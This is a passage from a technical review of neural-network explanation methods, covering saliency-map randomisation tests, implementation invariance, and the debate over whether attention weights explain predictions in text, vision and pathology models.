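With 196 image patches and outputs that never differ by more than 0.01, the distance between the two maps is at most 0.28. A small change in the function can therefore change the map only slightly. Plain gradients have no such guarantee, because a small ripple in the function can change them a lot. The limit is conservative, and a researcher cannot calculate it from a test set because it depends on the largest output difference across all inputs, including images with patches missing.

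Two models that agree on realistic inputs may differ on those damaged images. Lin and colleagues therefore distinguish weak from strong implementation invariance. The weak form requires two models to get the same map if they agree on every possible input. The strong form requires this even if the models agree on every realistic input but differ on others. A removal-based method has the strong property if it fills in missing features with values that fit the remaining ones.

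Suppose both thermometers read three degrees above normal, the average patient is at zero, and the model uses only thermometer 1. Shapley values average a feature's effect over every order of adding the features. If a missing reading counts as zero, the Shapley values are (3, 0). If the method instead infers the missing reading from the other thermometer, it can always recover reading 1 from reading 2, and the values are (1.5, 1.5).

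When the model switches to thermometer 2, the zero-filled map changes to (0, 3) and the inferred map stays at (1.5, 1.5). Both are correct, but they describe different things. Someone who wants to know what will happen when thermometer 2 breaks needs the zero-filled map. The inferred map shows which readings carry the information the model uses, as long as both thermometers work.

LRP lacks even the weak property, so its maps can change even when the function does not. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this for AttnLRP, a version for transformers that splits relevance equally between two numbers that the network multiplies. Take the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at the input (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network computes $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$, the scores are (6, 6, 12). If it computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$, they are (12, 6, 6). In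 both cases, setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24. LRP maps for separate paths, like those of Binder and colleagues, can therefore depend on how a network arranges its calculations as well as on the function it computes.

An input-level map cannot by itself establish how a network works internally, whether or not the method is implementation invariant. For example, the gradient (1.1, −1.1) in the two-pixel model could come from a strong skip connection and a weak branch, or from a branch alone.

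Studying the network's internal parts directly still leaves some ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that one circuit, meaning a set of network parts that carries out a computation, can fit several interpretations, and that one interpretation can fit several circuits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) builds on this finding.

### Finding out why the map held

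A researcher who finds that both accuracy and the map have survived a random layer can investigate in four steps:

1. Compare the predictions example by example, including the photograph that the map explains. Changes from one wrong class to another should count too. Dutta and colleagues left these out of their main figures, and including them would have raised the number of changed answers by 19% to 43% on three benchmarks.
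2. Compare the logits. The differences between logits matter most, since only they affect the prediction. The comparison should include inputs that separate features which normally occur together, because a switch between redundant features is invisible on ordinary test data.
3. Separate the contributions of the skip connection and the branch, and check whether the branch's part of the map changed. Binder and colleagues suggest applying the randomisation test to this part alone. The drawback is that researchers must work out the separation anew for each architecture.
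4. Randomise a critical layer and compare the maps again, choosing a layer that clearly changes the logits for the same photograph.

If randomising the critical layer changes the map, the method can respond to the weights, and the unchanged map at the robust layer becomes more credible. That map could still be wrong, because a noisy method would also respond. If randomising the critical layer does not change the map either, and a skip connection cannot explain this, the method is probably insensitive to the weights.

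All of this requires a standard for when a map has "stayed the same". Sundararajan and Taly's *A Note About* (2018), a reply to the early randomisation tests, shows that a raw similarity figure can mislead. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and integrated gradients with a black baseline gives all of them a score of zero. The rank correlation between absolute scores is therefore close to 1 for almost any two networks. With the black pixels left out, the correlation fell to about 0.4 after the output layer was randomised. Two maps made by multiplying the same image by unrelated sets of random numbers have a correlation of 0.42 on average, so a correlation of 0.4 is no evidence that the map stayed the same.

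*GNN-VIEW*, a tool published in October 2026 for inspecting weather and ocean models, includes this kind of comparison in its tests. The tests use a network that forecasts the weather from the two previous states of the atmosphere, six hours apart. A direct skip connection copies the latest value of each variable at each location to the output, and the rest of the network predicts the change. The latest temperature at a location should therefore score highly in a map of the temperature forecast there, even if every weight is random. With integrated gradients, the skip connection's contribution is that latest temperature minus its baseline.

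They randomised all the weights at once, five times, using different random numbers each time. The trained network's maps resembled the random networks' maps less than the random networks' maps resembled one another, so training had clearly affected the maps. They used an ordinary correlation because most of the scores were almost zero, which would have inflated a rank correlation. The results were similar for 50 randomly chosen forecasts and for the 50 with the largest errors.

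They also replaced high-scoring inputs with their long-term averages and measured how much the forecast changed. They never replaced the value that the skip connection copies. Replacing it would have changed the forecast directly, so any map that ranked that value first would have seemed faithful, whatever the map showed about the rest of the network. Among the remaining inputs, integrated gradients did identify those that affected the forecast most.

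One of their examples is a forecast for a location in Louisiana six hours after Hurricane Laura reached land in August 2020. The network predicted the temperature there well. The temperature field from six hours earlier was by far the highest-ranked input, with the scores concentrated around the location. The network predicted rainfall badly. The scores for that forecast were spread over many inputs, led by conditions at high altitude, and earlier rainfall was not among the top ten. The researchers suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that the network was relying on large-scale weather patterns instead of the processes that produce rain.

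The temperature map needs caution even though the forecast is accurate. The skip connection would produce a high score at the forecast location without any training, so only the scores at other locations and for other variables can show what the network learned. Because the researchers randomised all the weights together, their test does not show which layers those scores depend on. A developer could find out by subtracting the skip connection's contribution from the map and randomising the layers one at a time.

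## What follows when attention weights can be replaced without loss of accuracy?

Many networks that process text compute attention weights as part of making a prediction. These weights give one number per word, so they resemble a saliency map. The network computes them afresh for each text, whereas its trained weights stay fixed after training. Researchers can replace the attention weights, just as they can replace a layer, and see whether the output changes.

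### Attention as a weighted average

Take a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. An encoder turns the words of a review into vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$, called hidden states. A small trained module scores each hidden state, and a softmax turns these scores into attention weights $\alpha_t$, which are positive and sum to one. The classifier averages the hidden states using these weights and multiplies the result by its final trained weights $\theta$. Leaving out the bias, the logit is

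$$S(x) = \theta \cdot \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)$$

If "waste" has an attention weight of 0.8, then 80% of the average comes from its hidden state. But the weight is only one of the two factors in the formula, and a word with a large weight contributes nothing if its score $\theta \cdot h_t$ is zero. A large weight therefore doesn't show that "waste" is the reason for a negative prediction, though many papers have interpreted weights this way.

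A word's hidden state can also contain information about other words. Much of the debate concerns BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and pass information from word to word. The hidden state for "was" may therefore reflect the word "waste" later in the text.

### Comparing attention with other importance scores

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the size of the gradient, computed with the attention weights held fixed. The other, leave-one-out, was the change in the output after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. A τ of 0.40 means two measures put about 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated measures.

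The table gives average correlations for seven of their tasks, with a range where the averages differed between classes. Test scores are accuracy for the CNN questions and F1 for the other tasks. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive examples found. The averaging encoder processes each word separately, so each hidden state contains information from only one word.

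| Task | Test score (BiLSTM) | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.81 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.96 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Baseball or hockey posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.94 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
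| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.79 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia in hospital records | 0.92 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Test scores predicted these correlations poorly. The baseball and hockey classifier had an F1 of 0.94, but its attention weights were almost unrelated to either measure. The diabetes classifier had the lowest F1 of the six and some of the highest correlations.

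Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as ground truth. They acknowledged that many irrelevant words could add noise and lower τ. But noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, and that correlation was on average more than 0.2 higher. They suspected the BiLSTM was responsible for the gap, because it mixes information from different words before the attention module weighs them. The much higher correlations for the averaging encoder support this.

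Low agreement between attention weights and other importance measures is weak evidence against attention. According to Chaszczewicz, Neely and colleagues (2021) objected that judging attention by this comparison assumes one of the methods is nearly ideal, and they found little correlation among a range of importance measures.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace then kept the trained model and its hidden states fixed, shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times for each text, and recorded the median change in the output probabilities. The change was small for many texts, even where one word had held a large share of the attention.

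They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 in total variation, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between the weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the square of the distance used for the MNIST networks above. The divergence reaches its maximum of 0.69 when the two sets put their weight on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to this maximum.

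In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was". The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive in both cases, and shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

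Another example suggests why such replacements can be easy to find. A model read "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden" and answered the question "Where is Sandra?" The search moved the attention from one "garden" to the other, and the output changed by 0.003. The hidden states at both words probably encode "garden", so the model can get the answer from either. But a reader would interpret the two attention maps very differently, since one highlights where Sandra went and the other where John went.

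The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed the output considerably, and the search for alternative weights found only ones fairly similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these records are strong signs of diabetes, and that the prediction fails without enough attention to them.

### Uniform weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that some of these tasks may not need attention at all. They trained BiLSTM classifiers whose attention weights were fixed at $1/T$ for every word, and compared them with classifiers that learned their attention weights:

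| Task | F1, learned attention | F1, uniform attention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

On SST and the two news tasks, learned attention improved F1 by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They concluded that the news tasks could not test whether attention explains predictions and excluded them from their later experiments, but kept SST as a borderline case.

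That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The uniform classifier is a separate model whose encoder learned to work with equal weights. Its score shows that the task does not require learned attention, but a model trained with attention may still depend on it.

Consider three hypothetical models that read the review "what a waste". All three have a logit of −4.8, which gives a 0.008 probability that the review is positive:

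| Model | Attention weights | Word scores $\theta \cdot h_t$ | Logit | Logit with the weights reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (0, 0, −6) | −4.8 | −0.6 |
| Spread | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (−4.8, −4.8, −4.8) | −4.8 | −4.8 |
| Uniform | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | (−4.8, −4.8, −4.8) | −4.8 | −4.8 |

Reversing the attention weights shows whether a model trained with attention resembles the focused model or the spread one, which the uniform model's success does not show. The focused model's probability of "positive" rises from 0.008 to 0.35, while the spread model's stays the same. This difference would not affect accuracy, since both models still label the review negative. Jain and Wallace's shuffling experiment is therefore stronger evidence about a trained model than the uniform model's success, because it leaves the rest of the model unchanged and compares probabilities.

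Even so, a failed shuffling test does not show that the highlighted word was unimportant. In the spread model, the encoder may have passed the negative meaning of "waste" to all three hidden states. Deleting "waste" could then reverse the prediction, even though moving attention away from its hidden state does not. The attention map would have highlighted an important word, but the word's importance would not have come from the attention weights.

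The existence of alternative weights also shows little by itself. An average IMDb review has 179 words, and the classifier reduces them to a single number, so many sets of weights will give the same output. In the focused model, the weights could change to (0.2, 0, 0.8) without affecting the logit, but the divergence from the original weights would be only 0.04. The large divergences that Jain and Wallace found are stronger evidence.

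### Would a trained model produce the alternative weights?

Jain and Wallace chose new weights for each text separately and inserted them directly into the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that this bypasses the attention module, which computes the weights and was trained together with the rest of the network. Nobody had shown that a single model could produce such weights for every text. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that their alternative weights might be unlikely under the trained attention module.

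The objection that some of the alternative weights are unlikely is a strong reason not to treat them as equally good explanations. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the output hardly depends on the weights, because a model that gives the same output for almost any attention weights has that property even if some of those weights are unlikely.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first measured how much attention weights vary by chance, by training eight models from different random starting weights. The models' attention weights were surprisingly similar on SST, but on texts about patients without diabetes they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's divergent alternatives seemed less remarkable. Uniform weights lowered F1 on SST by only 0.009, so attention weights can be stable across training runs without being necessary for accuracy.

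They then trained complete models to imitate the ordinary model's outputs with different attention weights. For each text, the loss was

$$\text{TV}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the new model and $b$ the ordinary one, TV is the total variation between their outputs, and KL is another measure of how much their attention weights differ. A larger $\lambda$ gives a greater reward for different weights.

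To test whether the new weights were useful, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simpler classifier that processes each word without its context and takes its attention weights from another model. The table gives F1 scores for $\lambda = 0.001$. The last three columns show the simpler classifier's scores with weights from different sources.

| Task | Ordinary model | Adversarial model | Divergence of attention | Simple, uniform weights | Simple, ordinary model's weights | Simple, adversarial weights |
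|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.646 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.576 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.623 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.615 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On IMDb, the adversarial model performed as well as the ordinary one, with attention weights nearly as different as possible. This confirms part of Jain and Wallace's case, because a single trained model can produce such weights for a whole dataset. On Diabetes, an adversarial model trained with a smaller $\lambda$ matched the ordinary F1 of 0.775 at a divergence of 0.409, but its score fell at larger divergences. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that attention is easy to manipulate in most of these tasks, though less easy than the text-by-text search had suggested.

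"Attention is not not Explanation" puts more emphasis on its test with a simple classifier. The classifier did well with the ordinary model's attention weights and, except on the anaemia dataset, much worse with the adversarial ones. The paper concludes that ordinary attention weights capture something real about which words matter.

The weights do seem to identify words that are informative for the task. But we cannot tell from the simple classifier's score whether the BiLSTM that produced the weights depends on them. The spread model above could produce excellent weights, with 0.8 on "waste", even if its own predictions didn't depend on them. The adversarial weights were also likely to do badly, because the loss rewards putting weight on words that the ordinary model gives almost no weight, many of which are probably uninformative.

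Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that the answer depends on what an explanation is for. If a plausible explanation is enough, other explanations do not refute it. But they agree that the alternative weights should be a warning to anyone seeking the one faithful explanation.

### Transformers with random attention

In all of these experiments, the model either labelled a text or picked out an answer. Chaszczewicz notes that Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found attention more informative in other kinds of language task, and experiments on transformers suggest why.

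Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained transformers with two kinds of restricted attention. In one, the trained weights that determine attention stayed at their random initial values, but attention still varied with the text. In the other, a fixed random matrix mixed the words in the same way for every text. The researchers trained everything else as usual. Accuracy was:

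| Task | Standard transformer | Random attention that varies with the text | Fixed random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative Yelp reviews | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Looking up a value in a list of pairs | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| Following a chain of repeated symbols | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |

Fixed random mixing was enough for Yelp reviews. Dong and colleagues infer that a review's sentiment depends largely on its words taken together, so it matters little which words the network combines. In the lookup task, however, the input contains up to 30 pairs followed by a query that determines which pair the network must use, and no fixed mixture can pick out the right pair for every query.

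Like the uniform classifiers, these transformers were trained with restricted attention from the start. Their results therefore show which tasks need attention that adapts to the input, but not whether a standard transformer uses its attention when classifying Yelp reviews. It is safer to infer that a standard transformer uses its attention on the lookup task, because it must find the right pair somehow and the transformers with fixed mixing failed to do so.

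### Swapping attention between medical scans

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Maps*, replaced attention weights in trained models with weights that the models had computed themselves. This avoids much of the problem with shuffled weights. They used pairs of scans of the same part of the same patient, one plain and one taken after an injection of contrast agent, which makes some tissue easier to see. They trained versions of Qwen3-VL and MedGemma on such scans and asked them questions like whether a liver had one tumour or several.

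At each layer of these models, attention computes a weighted average of vectors called values, which carry the content of each image region. The researchers could therefore transfer either the attention weights or the values from one scan to the other and leave the other factor unchanged. For liver scans, they selected questions that a model answered wrongly from the plain scan and correctly from the contrast scan. Swapping at all layers changed accuracy by these percentage points:

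| Transferred | Qwen3-VL, into plain scan | Qwen3-VL, into contrast scan | MedGemma, into plain scan | MedGemma, into contrast scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | +22.4 | −8.0 | +34.8 | −12.3 |
| Values | +37.6 | −24.9 | +57.8 | −32.1 |

Values had the larger effect in every comparison, but attention weights clearly mattered too. The effect sizes call for caution because Zhao and colleagues used only questions that the models had answered wrongly from the plain scan and correctly from the contrast scan. Any disturbance could therefore only raise accuracy on the plain scan and lower it on the contrast scan. The selection also favours questions where a small change in probability can change the answer. Transferring the contrast scan's attention weights raised Qwen3-VL's probability of the correct answer by an average of only 1.39 points.

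The attention maps for the two scans looked much alike, even though one scan led to a wrong answer and the other to a right one. Zhao and colleagues support this with high cosine similarities, which are weak evidence when maps have no negative scores, as in the qZACH-ViT example. But the value swaps show directly that an attention map leaves out the values, which can change the answer. With the plain scan's attention weights unchanged, the contrast scan's values corrected more than a third of Qwen3-VL's answers and more than half of MedGemma's.

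### Attention heatmaps in pathology

Attention heatmaps are especially common in pathology, where a slide may be divided into thousands of image patches. In the simplest models, an encoder processes each patch separately and the classifier takes an attention-weighted average of the encodings, as in the formula above. The mixing that Jain and Wallace blamed in BiLSTMs therefore does not occur between patches.

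In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) compared six explanation methods on ten pathology datasets. They removed patches in order of score, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up, and measured the gap between the resulting changes in the prediction. A faithful heatmap should produce a large gap. Attention heatmaps were unfaithful in almost all cases, while integrated gradients, LRP and a method that runs the model on one patch at a time did consistently better. Attention weights are also unsigned and not specific to a class, so an attention heatmap cannot show whether a highlighted patch counts for or against a diagnosis.

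Removing patches changes the input, and the model then computes new attention weights for the remaining patches. The test therefore measures whether the heatmap identifies important patches, not how the output depends on the weights. *CVTA* (2026) presents a model for predicting irregularly recorded time series and tests it by changing only the weights. Setting the three largest weights to zero and rescaling the rest substantially increased the prediction error. This model therefore differs from the spread model, whose output would not have changed, but the result does not show that the weights rank the variables correctly.

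Developers can also train a model so that its attention has more effect on its predictions. Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Intervention in Attention Multiple Instance Learning For Digital Pathology*, added a training objective that measures and increases this effect. Their models performed about as well as strong existing ones on four pathology datasets, but removing the most attended patches lowered their confidence more than it did for a standard attention model. *CAR-MIL* (2026) similarly reports more reliable attention with competitive classification performance. A pathologist could see similar accuracy figures for such a model and a standard one, even though the attention heatmap is a better guide to the specially trained model's predictions.

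## How far can the randomisation test itself be trusted?

The parameter randomisation test drew criticism within months of its first use in 2018. Most critics agree that a saliency map should depend on the weights of the network it explains. They object to how researchers score the test, especially to ranking saliency methods by how much their maps change.

### Why noise scores well

On the usual scoring, a method does better the less its maps from before and after randomisation resemble each other. Binder and colleagues proved that this favours random numbers. Their first theorem concerns SSIM, which compares two maps patch by patch. For matching patches $A$ and $B$, with means $\mu$ and variances $\sigma^2$, it is

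$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\sigma_{AB} + C_2)\,(2\mu_A\mu_B + C_1)}{(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2)\,(\mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2 + C_1)}$$

The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the fraction stable when a patch is almost blank. Only the covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ depends on whether the two patches have their high scores in the same places. It is positive if they do and zero if the patches are unrelated.

The theorem takes the means and variances as given and assumes that the covariance is not negative. The expected SSIM is then smallest when the covariance is zero, and this minimum is at most $C_2/(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2)$. If both patches have the same mean and a variance of 1, and $C_2$ is 0.01, a covariance of 0.5 gives an SSIM of 0.50 and a covariance of zero gives 0.005. A method that ignores the network and draws a new random number for every pixel has an average covariance of zero, so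 it gets the lowest expected SSIM, which is the best possible score on this test.

Other measures have the same weakness. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps.

Noise can also improve the test score of a method that does use the network. Suppose a method's maps from before and after randomisation have a correlation of 0.6, because the trained and randomised networks respond to some of the same pixels. Adding independent noise to each map, with the same variance as the map's values, leaves the covariance unchanged but doubles the variances, so the correlation falls to 0.3. The method then seems more sensitive to the weights, although the noise contains no information about them.

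The gradients of deep ReLU networks fluctuate much like noise, and Binder and colleagues suspect that this explains why gradient methods do so well on the randomisation test. They rescaled the maps from the original and randomised networks to a common scale and measured the mean squared difference between them. For gradient and integrated gradients maps, the result was close to 2, the value for unrelated maps that average zero. But a faithful method would also produce unrelated maps if the two networks had nothing in common, so the score cannot distinguish noise from real sensitivity.

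Computing the map twice on the same network would expose a method that draws new random numbers each time. It would not expose a noisy gradient, which is the same whenever the image and the weights are the same. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore varied the image slightly. They made 50 copies of each image with a little random noise added, averaged the 50 maps, and compared the averages. If $M(x; \theta)$ is the map before randomisation and $M(x; \tilde\theta)$ the map after it, their score is

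$$\rho\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M(x_i; \theta),\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M(x_i; \tilde\theta)\Big)$$

where $\rho$ is the similarity measure (here SSIM), $x_i$ is the $i$-th noisy copy and $N$ is 50. More copies changed the results little.

On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, averaging made the gradient methods look considerably worse but barely affected guided backpropagation or LRP-z⁺, a version of LRP that passes on only positive contributions. Noise had therefore been making the gradient methods look better. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Roughly nine tenths of the gap remained, so the kind of noise that averaging removes cannot explain most of it.

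Averaging also changes what the test measures. Users of an ordinary gradient map see the noise too, and Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that removing it before the test may misrepresent how the method performs in use.

### What should survive randomisation

A cascade starts at the output, so the lower layers keep their trained weights until late in the test, and some of a map's structure should survive until then. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, the workshop paper that preceded *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) suggested that low-level features dominate the maps, which they considered a fault in the methods. Binder and colleagues argue that this is partly correct behaviour, because a pixel that the lower layers ignore cannot affect anything above them, whatever the upper weights are.

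To illustrate this, Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16's weights up to layer 12 and randomised the rest five times. Both before and after randomisation, the LRP maps highlighted facial features, a hat, the outline of a fish, a golf ball and a flagstick, and largely left out the surface of a lake, skin and grass. They then used LRP to explain the total activation at layer 12, without the layers above it. The lake and the grass already contributed little to that activation.

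The examples cover only a few photographs and one saliency method. The argument is also exact only for pixels to which the lower layers do not respond at all, and a trained network probably responds at least slightly to a lake. It gives a reason to expect some similarity but does not establish how much.

Their second theorem deals with the opposite case, features to which the lower layers respond strongly. For example, a unit just above the last trained layer might receive input from 10 strongly active channels and 10 weakly active ones, with every strong activation at least three times as large as any weak one. If the unit's weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero, each group's total contribution is random, but the strong group's varies at least three times as widely.

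Suppose the strong group's contribution happens to be positive. The probability that the weak group's contribution is larger still is at most

$$P(Z \ge K) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{K}{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\text{number of weak channels}}{\text{number of strong channels}}}$$

Here $K$ is the ratio of the strong activations to the weak ones, and $Z$ follows a Cauchy distribution, the distribution of the ratio of two normal variables with mean zero. With groups of equal size, the probability is 0.10 when $K = 3$ and 0.03 when $K = 10$. With nine weak channels for each strong one and $K = 3$, it rises to 0.25.

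When the later layers are randomised, the regions that strongly activate the last trained layer will probably still contribute most to the output, even though the output has changed. Binder and colleagues estimated the probability that less strongly activated regions would contribute more, using the activations of three trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet images, and found it rather low. They also show that gradient times input, Shapley values and one version of LRP give larger scores to inputs that make larger positive contributions, so maps from these methods should keep highlighting the same regions. The plain gradient of a unit with respect to an input depends on the weight, not the input's size, so the theorem gives no reason to expect gradient maps to persist.

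The proof covers a single unit, and its extension to whole networks rests on examples. The proof also concerns the size of contributions more than their direction. A new random weight is as likely to be negative as positive. If a channel's activation is 3 and its weight changes from 0.5 to −0.5, its contribution changes from 1.5 to −1.5. A map of absolute values would show no change, but a signed map should change sign at that point. Binder and colleagues agree that the test is most misleading with absolute scores.

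Their argument is a reason to discount a partial resemblance between signed maps, but not a nearly perfect one. The SplitLRP maps described earlier hardly changed, so they still fail the test. Zimmermann and Loho, who developed SplitLRP, cite the criticism by Binder and colleagues but still use the test as a complementary comparison of how sensitive methods are to the weights.

### Randomising from the input upwards

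Binder and colleagues suggested that randomising the layers in sequence from the input might work better, because it destroys the strongly active features first. Hedström and colleagues tried both directions on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. In either direction, accuracy on ImageNet fell to about 0.1%, the level of guessing, as soon as they randomised the first layer in the sequence.

The maps differed greatly. When the cascade started at the input, SSIM fell faster for all the methods, and the differences between them were smaller. Guided backpropagation and LRP-z⁺, which had seemed almost unaffected by the weights in the usual order, now changed with them. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

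This shows that guided backpropagation maps do depend on trained weights, mainly those in the lower layers, but it does not answer the original criticism. Randomising the lower layers changes the features themselves, so even a method that merely traced active features would produce a new map. Only randomising the upper layers tests whether a map reflects how the network turns features into classes.

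Randomising one layer at a time can give a different result from randomising layers cumulatively. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) presents a method for explaining how far apart a network places two inputs, and tests it on pictures of a bee and a fly. When the weights were shuffled cumulatively, from either end of the network, the correlation with the original map stayed between −0.24 and 0.30. When one layer was shuffled at a time, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.92. The 0.92 came from shuffling the fourth layer, and might mean that the method misses that layer's influence or that the layer has little influence on the distance. To tell which, we would also need to measure how much the distance itself changed.

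### A conflict with occlusion

If the randomisation test measured faithfulness, it should rank methods in roughly the same order as other tests of faithfulness. Binder and colleagues compared it with occlusion, which hides parts of the image and records how the prediction changes. They used the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images and the networks ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0.

For each image, they found the 30 small regions with the highest average saliency scores and replaced them one by one with the same regions from a blurred copy. Blurring removes texture but roughly preserves colour, so the altered image looks more natural than one with black squares. If a map highlights the regions that matter, the probability of the predicted class should fall quickly.

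Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on this test. But in the randomisation test, guided backpropagation did worse than all three gradient methods. Löffler and colleagues' experiments on time series, described earlier, produced a similar conflict.

Occlusion also has flaws as a standard. Binder and colleagues accept that it creates partly implausible images and that different ways of hiding a region give different results. Blurring may favour methods that highlight outlines. It barely changes a patch of plain sky but greatly changes one with sharp edges, so an edge detector that used no information about the network might still select patches whose blurring harms the prediction. Including an edge detector in the comparison would have shown how much of guided backpropagation's advantage came from this effect.

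The two tests also differ in that occlusion measures whether the highlighted regions matter to one trained network, while randomisation measures whether the map would have been different if the network had learned nothing. A method that always highlights the main object may therefore do well only on the occlusion test. Binder and colleagues object that nobody deploys a randomised network, so it is unclear what practical property the randomisation test measures. But the randomised network serves as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial, so it does not need to be useful in itself.

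### Signs and shared zeros

Sundararajan and Taly attributed the apparent failure of integrated gradients in the 2018 workshop paper to an analysis that ignored the signs of the scores and included the black pixels, whose shared zeros inflate the rank correlation, as described earlier.

How much they inflate it is easy to calculate. Suppose two maps share zeros at a proportion $p$ of their pixels and have unrelated positive scores at the rest. For a large image, their rank correlation is about

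$$\frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

This gives 0.86 when half of the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are, roughly the share on MNIST.

When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the rank correlation between the trained and randomised networks' maps fell to zero, even with the black pixels included. In pictures with separate colours for positive and negative scores, parts of an 8 switched colour as the cascade went on. The trained network's map tended to mark whole strokes, while the random networks' maps looked disjointed. The total score also shrank towards zero, as completeness requires when the digit's logit collapses. Software that scales every map to the same brightness range hides this shrinkage.

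Their note covers one method on one set of images, and they say it does not show that saliency methods are trustworthy. Adebayo and colleagues address the criticism in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which reports rank correlations both with and without the signs of the saliency values.

Later researchers have not settled on one way to handle the sign of saliency scores. *Playing the Network Backward* uses absolute values because sign conventions may differ between the original and randomised maps. Cedro and Chlebus re-initialised ten randomly chosen layers and scored each method by one minus the absolute value of the correlation between its maps before and after. If every score in a map changed sign, the correlation would be −1 and the measured change would be zero, even though every pixel that had supported the class would now count against it.

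How researchers rescale the maps also affects the comparison. Dividing by the largest score, as is common for display, makes the comparison depend on a single extreme pixel. Binder and colleagues recommend dividing by the square root of the average squared score, which is more stable.

### The choice of task

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld argue that some saliency methods fail the randomisation test because of the images used rather than a flaw in the method. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network uses the digit and a random network may respond to it too. Both saliency maps may then be correct to highlight the digit, so their similarity is not evidence against the method.

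They express this in the language of causal inference. The task determines what the network learns and also which images researchers test it on, so it confounds the comparison. Their remedy is to consider several tasks $t$ in which the same image $x$ could occur, and to weight the differences by how probable each task is:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[M(x; \theta_t) - M(x; \tilde\theta)\big] \Pr(t \mid x)$$

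Here $\theta_t$ stands for weights trained on task $t$. The original test corresponds to using only the natural task.

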